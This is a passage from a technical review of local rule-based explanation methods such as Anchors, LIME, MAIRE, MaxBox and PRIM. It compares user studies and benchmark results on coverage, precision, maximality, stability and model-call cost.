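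Participants could choose "I don't know" instead of answering. The last two columns of the table multiply the reported averages, so they are approximate.

| Task and explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 36% |
| Income, one LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28% |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 0% |
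| Reoffending, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 11% |
| Reoffending, one LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 1% |
| Reoffending, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 1% |
| Image 1, LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% | 30% |
| Image 1, anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% | 2% |
| Image 2, LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% | 13% |
| Image 2, anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% | 0% |

On the income task, anchors barely changed the number of right answers and eliminated the wrong ones, while LIME increased the right answers but left many wrong ones. Anchors are better on this task if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. On the reoffending task, LIME was clearly better after one explanation, because participants answered twice as many cases with the same precision. Participants were faster with anchors on every task. On income, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5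 with LIME.

After a second explanation, users shown anchors answered 62.3% of the income cases and 45.4% of the reoffending cases. More rules raised coverage, as they do for simulated users, but precision fell on the income cases.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticise this design because letting people skip cases favours very specific explanations, and because participants could do well by guessing the true label when the model was usually right. Their own study required an answer to every case and balanced the cases by whether the model was correct. It also measured how well people predicted the model's outputs after seeing the same examples without explanations. They collected over 2,100 responses from 32 students on movie reviews and income data.

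On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 70.7%, and anchors raised it by 5.0. Only LIME's gain was statistically significant. On the reviews, both gains were below 2 points. The confidence intervals extended about 9 points either way, so the study does not establish that LIME beats anchors.

The two studies measure different parts of the trade-off. Requiring an answer for every case sets coverage to 100%, which removes the main advantage of a rule, namely that people can tell when it does not apply. Allowing "I don't know" keeps that advantage, but comparisons then depend on how cautious people are. A study could measure both by asking for an answer and a confidence rating for every case, then plotting accuracy against the share of cases above each confidence level.

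Sharma and colleagues showed 25 people only the words from an explanation and asked them to guess the model's label for the document. People guessed correctly for 75% of MAIRE's explanations and 70% of anchors on newsgroup posts, and for 67% and 62% on film reviews. The test used only ten documents per dataset, and it counted "cannot infer" as an error, which penalized caution. Explanations could contain up to ten words, but in the published examples anchors had far fewer than MAIRE's explanations, so they gave people less information.

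In their 2026 work on semi-factuals, Aryal and Keane measured preference rather than prediction. Besides their study of longer explanations, they asked another 15 people to choose between pairs of "even if" sentences about loans. Both sentences in a pair changed the same feature, but one changed it much further. People found the larger change more useful 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% for refused ones. This suggests that people value wide ranges, though the preferred sentences also scored better on how strongly a second feature supported the outcome.

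People's preferences may be a poor guide to which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. A useful experiment would test whether people who see a wide box predict the model's output better than people who see a narrow one.

Some studies show people part of the trade-off. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) describes slides that showed an anchor for the prediction "edible" with a stated certainty of 97.2%. They also showed shorter lists of the anchor's conditions, so that people could see how much each part added to the certainty.

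Language models could replace human participants and make such studies much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated users can answer without using the explanations. If a language model can guess the black box's answer from the input alone, the accuracy of its guesses reveals little about the rule.

### Rule length

A stricter precision requirement tends to make rules longer. In the *ReasonX* comparison, the average anchor grew from 1.62 to 2.66 conditions as the required confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

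Limiting a rule's length can lower both its precision and its coverage. For the bank that refuses everyone whose scores add up to 10 or less, the rule "both scores at most 5" is pure and covers 25% of the square. The highest precision that a one-condition rule around (2, 2) can reach is 0.90, with "x₁ at most 2", and that rule covers only 20%, so the second condition is worth the extra length here.

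MAIRE lets the user set a maximum number of conditions, K. It removes conditions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal adds the most coverage while keeping precision above the floor. If no condition qualifies and the rule still has more than K conditions, it removes the one whose removal lowers precision least. The length limit therefore takes priority over the precision floor, so a user who sets both should check the final rule's precision.

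### Stability across reruns

Two runs of a method can give the same person different rules with nearly identical scores. Suppose 59% of applicants have x₂ of at most 4, so box B covers 0.59 and box A covers 0.60. If each run estimates coverage from a new sample of 1,000 applicants, box B will appear to have higher coverage about a third of the time. The applicant would then get a rule about her savings instead of her income, although the method's average coverage would barely change.

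The output of Anchors also varies because its search treats candidates as equally good if their precisions are within a tolerance of 0.1. A smaller tolerance would make the choice more consistent but require more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues left the effect of this and other settings to future work. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the choice between the two rules is still arbitrary. When their scores are so close, showing both rules would be more honest.

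Surrogate trees are more stable in this respect because the same tree always gives the same rule, though retraining the tree can change the rule. *ReasonX* includes an example with two trees trained on separate halves of the income data. Their rules for one person had the same limits on age and education and differed only slightly in the upper limit on capital gains, which was 5,095.5 in one and 5,119 in the other.

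Müller and colleagues test stability across models by training 50 similarly accurate neural networks for each task. They take a low spread in precision and F1 as a sign of robustness, but allow the number of rules to vary because some networks may be harder to explain. This checks whether the quality of the rules is stable, but not whether their content is.

### The cost of model calls

Higher precision floors also require more model calls, since establishing a precision of 0.99 takes about five times as many agreeing samples as establishing 0.95. On tabular data, MAIRE avoids this increase by calling the model only once for each training row. Its search then runs for about 2,500 steps without further calls, but it gets no information about how the model behaves between training rows.

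MAnchors makes fewer calls to the model by storing rules from the early stages of previous searches, when the rules still have high coverage and low precision. For a new case, it takes the stored rule from a similar earlier case, replaces the rule's features with the closest matches from the new case, and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. For the language model Llama 3 8B, this cut the number of samples by 87% and made explanations 8.7 times faster.

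Reusing rules can reduce coverage and stability. Suppose the adapted rule for an applicant at (2, 2) is box B. The search can only add conditions to this rule, so the final rule's coverage cannot exceed 0.40, whereas a new search could have found box A. Her explanation may therefore depend on which applicants requested explanations before her.

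## How region methods compare on all three measures

In 2023, Dandl and colleagues scored four methods on coverage, precision and maximality together. They adapted MaxBox, PRIM and MAIRE to explain single predictions and used Anchors as the baseline. The six datasets were all small:

| Dataset | Output | Rows | Numeric features | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | two classes | 768 | 8 | 0 |
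| Tic-tac-toe | two classes | 958 | 0 | 9 |
| Contraceptive choice (cmc) | three classes | 1,473 | 2 | 7 |
| Vehicle | four classes | 846 | 18 | 0 |
| Air pollution (no2) | number | 500 | 7 | 0 |
| Plasma retinol | number | 315 | 10 | 3 |

They set aside five random rows of each dataset as query points and trained four models on the rest: a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer, a linear model and a "hyperbox model". The hyperbox model outputs only whether an input lands in the same leaf of a decision tree as the query point, so the inputs with the same output as the query point form exactly one box. Six datasets, four models and five query points per dataset make 120 cases per method.

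Dandl and colleagues built boxes with each method twice, once from training rows and once from uniform samples. They used only points inside the largest local box, which is the region formed by the query point's single-feature ranges. This left an average of 184 training rows or 1,621 samples. They then scored every box on the training data and on 1,000 new uniform samples from the largest local box.

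### How MaxBox searches

MaxBox starts with the largest local box and shrinks it to the pure box with the most data points, using a technique called branch and bound that discards candidates once they can no longer win:

1. Label each point positive if the model's output is in the target range and negative otherwise.
2. Pick a negative point inside the current box. Make new boxes that exclude it, each by cutting one feature just below or just above that point's value.
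3. Drop any new box that has lost the query point.
4. If a new box is pure and holds more points than the best pure box so far, store it as the best.
5. If it is impure, work out the most points that any pure box inside it could hold. Keep it for further cutting only if that number beats the best so far.
6. Stop when no impure boxes remain, and return the best pure one.

In the running example, suppose the data contain many evenly spread refusals but only two approvals, at (7, 5) and (8, 9). MaxBox first cuts away (8, 9), which leaves one box with x₁ below 8 and another with x₂ below 9. Both still contain (7, 5), so it cuts again. The largest pure boxes it finds are one with x₁ below 7 and one with x₂ below 5, each with the other feature free. It returns the first because that box holds more refusals. The returned box has a precision of 1 on the data but only about 0.91 under a uniform distribution,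 because it includes part of the approval corner.

### How PRIM searches

PRIM also starts with the largest local box, but it removes a thin slice at a time and never compares whole alternative boxes:

1. For each numeric feature, consider cutting off the 5% of points with the lowest values or the 5% with the highest. For each categorical feature, consider dropping one value. No cut may remove the query point.
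2. Make the cut that leaves the highest precision. Break ties by coverage, and any remaining ties at random.
3. Repeat until the box is pure.
4. Try adding slices back. A slice on a numeric feature must hold at least 5% as many points as the box, and the enlarged box must stay pure. Add the largest such slice, and repeat until none qualifies.

With plenty of uniform data, PRIM does well on the running example. The top slice of x₁ always contains a larger share of approvals than the top slice of x₂, so PRIM keeps cutting x₁. After ten cuts, the upper limit of x₁ is 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 5.99, and the box is pure. PRIM cannot add back the missing 0.01, because a slice with enough points would reach past 6 and bring in approvals. The result is almost exactly box A, but strictly it is not maximal.

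Dandl and colleagues changed MAIRE less. They raised its minimum precision from 0.95 to 1, let it choose among the values of a categorical feature, and stopped it 100 steps after its precision first fell below 1. MAIRE grows a box from the query point, whereas MaxBox and PRIM shrink one.

### Peeling and pasting after the search

After a search, Dandl and colleagues run a repair step that first draws 500 uniform samples from the finished box. If any of them gets a different answer, it draws 100 samples from a strip along each side, a tenth of the feature's range wide, and peels off the strip with the lowest precision relative to its size. It does the same for single categorical values, and repeats this until every strip it could peel looks pure.

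Then it adds the largest neighbouring strip or category whose new samples all get the right answer. If none qualifies, it halves the strip width.

This repair works well on the MaxBox result above. About 43 of the 500 samples would be approvals. The strip from x₁ = 6 to 7 is 60% approvals, compared with 14% for the top strip of x₂, so the repair removes the x₁ strip and produces box A. But it would leave the PRIM box at 5.99, since even the repair's narrowest strip would extend past 6.

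The peeling can also stop too soon. Suppose the bank approved applicants in a small square inside box A, with x₁ from 3 to 4 and x₂ from 6 to 7. The 500 samples would probably include about eight of these approvals. But all four edge strips of box A are pure, so under the published pseudocode the repair would peel nothing and return an impure box.

### Coverage and precision

With boxes built from training data and no post-processing, MaxBox had the highest precision on both the training data and the new samples. PRIM had the largest coverage on average, but its boxes included new samples with outputs outside the target range. Every box from every method contained its query point.

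The statistical tests in the preprint's appendix support only part of this ranking. On new samples, PRIM's coverage differed clearly from MaxBox's, with a p-value that rounds to zero. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Because Dandl and colleagues ran 36 tests, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The difference in precision had a p-value of 0.025, which does not meet that threshold. PRIM's precision may be lower than MaxBox's, but 120 cases were too few to confirm it.

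Building boxes from uniform samples raised coverage and precision slightly on new samples. The gain in precision was significant for PRIM and Anchors but not for MaxBox or MAIRE.

Dandl and colleagues report that post-processing raised both coverage and precision for all methods, but a result in the appendix conflicts with this. For PRIM boxes built from training data, the test for higher coverage on new samples gave a p-value of 1, which suggests that coverage fell. A drop would make sense, since peeling removes the impure parts that had made PRIM's boxes large.

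### Why maximality fell from 60% to 6%

The table gives the share of boxes that passed the maximality test, before and after post-processing, and the average number of model calls.

| Method | Built from | Maximal on training data | Maximal on new samples | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | training data | 60% → 42% | 6% → 41% | 184 → 55,769 |
| PRIM | training data | 42% → 37% | 18% → 39% | 184 → 46,070 |
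| MAIRE | training data | 18% → 41% | 4% → 41% | 184 → 68,126 |
| Anchors | training data | 27% → 42% | 16% → 40% | 26,402 → 94,448 |
| MaxBox | samples | 23% → 45% | 24% → 43% | 1,621 → 37,627 |
| PRIM | samples | 20% → 42% | 25% → 39% | 1,621 → 42,958 |
| MAIRE | samples | 6% → 41% | 11% → 35% | 1,621 → 92,976 |
| Anchors | samples | 31% → 42% | 18% → 36% | 77,818 → 129,276 |

MaxBox built from training data passed in about 72 of 120 cases (60%) when the test used the same data, but in only about 7 when the test used new samples. The 60% therefore mostly measures how well the search fitted the training rows. With so few rows, a box can be bounded by known wrong answers on every side and still have plenty of room to grow.

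Most of the original MaxBox boxes probably had room to grow. Their low pass rate on new samples does not by itself prove that they were much too small, since even box A fails such a test 40% of the time. A maximal box with six sides like box A's upper limit, each passing independently, would pass only about 5% of the time. But post-processed boxes passed about 40% of the time on the same kind of samples, so the test was not that strict here.

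MaxBox passed the maximality test only 60% of the time, even on its own data. This may seem odd, since a search that finds the pure box with the most points should leave no point that the box could still include. One possible reason is that the search ignores rows outside the largest local box, whereas the test may count them.

Without post-processing, MaxBox's maximality rate on new samples rose from 6% to 24% when it had about nine times as many points to search. Post-processing brought every method to between 35% and 45%, whichever data the test used. With 120 cases, differences of a few percentage points mean little, so there is no good evidence that any search method produces more maximal boxes than another after post-processing.

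The repair added about 57,000 model calls on average. For MaxBox built from training data, it raised the total from 184 calls to about 300 times as many. MaxBox needed fewer calls in total, 37,627, when it started from uniform samples, presumably because the repair had less to fix. That is still a lot if each call costs money, as it can with a large language model.

### Rerunning the methods

Dandl and colleagues also ran every method five more times on the same cases. For each rerun, they divided the number of evaluation points in both the original box and the new one by the number in either, then took the lowest of the five results. A method that returned box A once and box B the next time would score 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, under a uniform distribution.

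PRIM was not robust by this measure, because it breaks ties at random and an early cut can lead to a quite different box. Post-processing also made the methods less stable, because each run draws new samples. Someone who wants a repeatable explanation might prefer a MaxBox box without post-processing, even though it is less likely to be maximal.

### Did every method beat Anchors?

According to Dandl and colleagues, all three adapted methods outperformed Anchors on coverage, precision and model calls. The claim about calls is plainly true before post-processing, when Anchors used 26,402 calls and the others 184. The appendix is less kind to the other two claims. These are its p-values for the comparisons with Anchors, for boxes built from training data without post-processing:

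| Score | MaxBox | PRIM | MAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, training data | 0.618 | 0.579 | 0.473 |
| Coverage, new samples | 0.044 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Coverage of connected points, training data | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.127 |
| Coverage of connected points, new samples | 0.035 | 0.059 | under 0.001 |
| Precision, training data | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Precision, new samples | under 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.004 |

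Nine of the 18 differences are significant at the threshold of 0.0014, one of them only barely. None of the differences in coverage on training data is near the threshold. On new samples, only MaxBox differs significantly from Anchors in precision. The test checks only whether two sets of scores differ, not which is higher.

This does not show that the methods are equally good. The rank-sum test treats the scores of two methods as unrelated groups, although both methods explained the same 120 cases. A test that compared them case by case might well have found more differences. Cases that share a model and a dataset are also not fully independent, so any p-value here is less exact than it looks.

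Anchors was also at a disadvantage because its search could not merge any of the 20 bins for each numeric feature. With bins of equal width in the running example, the best pure anchor for (2, 2) would cover 0.05 of the square, compared with 0.60 for box A. Dandl and colleagues say there is no established way to choose bins for Anchors, so they had to choose their own. But five of the six datasets have numeric features, and on those the results depend on the bins as much as on the search. The benchmark also required Anchors to reach a precision of 1, although the method was designed for 0.95.

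### Comparing boxes by volume

Havasi and colleagues tested how much coverage a more careful search can gain when precision is held high. They compared their search, which uses the MaxBox algorithm as a subroutine, with the greedy search and with a ball around the query point. All three methods had to reach 99% purity with 99% confidence. Purity here means agreement between a simple stand-in and the model, a random forest.

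The table covers linear stand-ins and averages over 20 query points. The fourth column spreads the difference in volume over all the features.

| Dataset (features) | Log₁₀ volume, greedy | Log₁₀ volume, their search | Sides longer by a factor of | Model calls, greedy | Model calls, their search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
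| Wine (13) | 3.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 688,000 | 70,000 |
| Boston housing (13) | −0.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 678,000 | 75,000 |
| Cancer (30) | 6.2 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

The search by Havasi and colleagues found larger regions than the greedy search on every dataset and used far fewer calls. The ball method found the smallest regions. They say their method needed the fewest calls on four of the five datasets. That is true with decision-tree stand-ins, but with linear stand-ins the ball method used fewer calls on Boston, wine and cancer.

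Havasi and colleagues did not score maximality, but another of their experiments shows why it matters. They took a linear stand-in that gave one feature no weight, and computed boxes for two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much narrower along that feature for the model that used it, so box width could expose a misleading explanation. For one query point in the Boston data, however, the box was narrow even though the model ignored the feature, and a reader would have wrongly concluded that the feature mattered. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to their search not always finding the largest box.

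These tests did not include Anchors or any method from the 2023 benchmark, so their volumes can't be used to extend the benchmark's ranking. The tests suggest that a box search can stay practical at 30 features, whereas the 2023 benchmark stopped at 18.

### Precision error against Anchors

In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) fix the maximum length of a rule and search for the most accurate rule within that limit. They sample inputs, query the model, and give the results to a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution under stated conditions. They treat the rule as a complete classifier that predicts the query point's answer where the rule applies and the opposite everywhere else, and the solver minimises the share of wrong predictions.

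This objective rewards coverage as well as precision. In the running example, box A has the lowest error. It gets 16% of inputs wrong, because the model refuses that share of inputs outside it. Box C gets 20% wrong, the whole square 24% and box B 36%. A poor rule can still score well under this objective when the answer is rare. If 1% of inputs get the answer, a rule that covers a different 0.5% gets only 1.5% of all inputs wrong, yet it is wrong almost everywhere it applies. Koriche and colleagues prove a bound on the average error over query points but acknowledge that it does not hold for every point.

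The test used neural networks for 25 datasets, with 100 query points each and at most five conditions per rule. The score was precision error (1 minus precision), measured on 1,000 uniform samples. Averaged over the datasets, the error was 0.18 for the full method, 0.22 for a faster version and 0.51 for Anchors. The full method had a lower error than Anchors on every dataset. The faster version did worse than Anchors only on nomao, where its error was 0.35, compared with 0.30 for Anchors.

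These gaps are so large that they probably come more from the set-up than from the searches. Anchors had an error of 0.97 on the credit-approval data. Koriche and colleagues explain that the rules from Anchors sometimes predicted a different class from the model's own answer for the query point. Such a rule is not an anchor for that point under Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, so the test may not have run Anchors as intended.

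The samples were also unrealistic. The tests turned each numeric feature into three yes-or-no features, one per bin, and then set each of these at random. A real flower in the iris data falls into exactly one bin for each of its four measurements. Only (3/8)⁴, or about 2%, of the random inputs meet that condition, and low error on the rest has little bearing on real flowers.

Better rules also took longer to find. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the full method averaged about 60 seconds, its time limit, on 16 of the 25 datasets. The faster version often took a few seconds or less.

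### Evaluations since 2025

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to report coverage, precision and maximality together. Benchmarks usually report coverage and precision along with speed or rule length.

*MiSS* reports higher precision but lower coverage than Anchors on two collections of three-dimensional shapes. Each of its rules lists parts of an object that are enough to preserve the prediction, and coverage is the share of test combinations of parts that include every listed part. *ReasonX* also measures rule length and running time, and it ran 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors.

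*MAnchors* measures how much coverage its faster search loses. For Llama 3 8B on film reviews, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 while rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. For the smaller language model Gemma 2 2B, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on one set of reviews and from 0.50 to 0.48 on news articles. *MAnchors* calls these changes modest, though the drop from 0.17 to 0.13 is nearly a quarter. A maximality score would show whether the extra conditions were necessary.

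Logic-based methods mostly don't need to measure precision, because they prove that the prediction holds. Of the three measures, Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore score only coverage. They count the real rows in each region, but a dataset may have too few rows near the query point, so they also make 100 artificial inputs by slightly altering feature values and report the share that falls in the region. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) makes generality the goal for models built from many decision trees. Such methods need access to the model's internals, so they cannot replace a benchmark for black boxes, but they could help to build one. On a model that a solver can analyse, an evaluator could check without sampling error whether a box from MaxBox or PRIM is pure and maximal.
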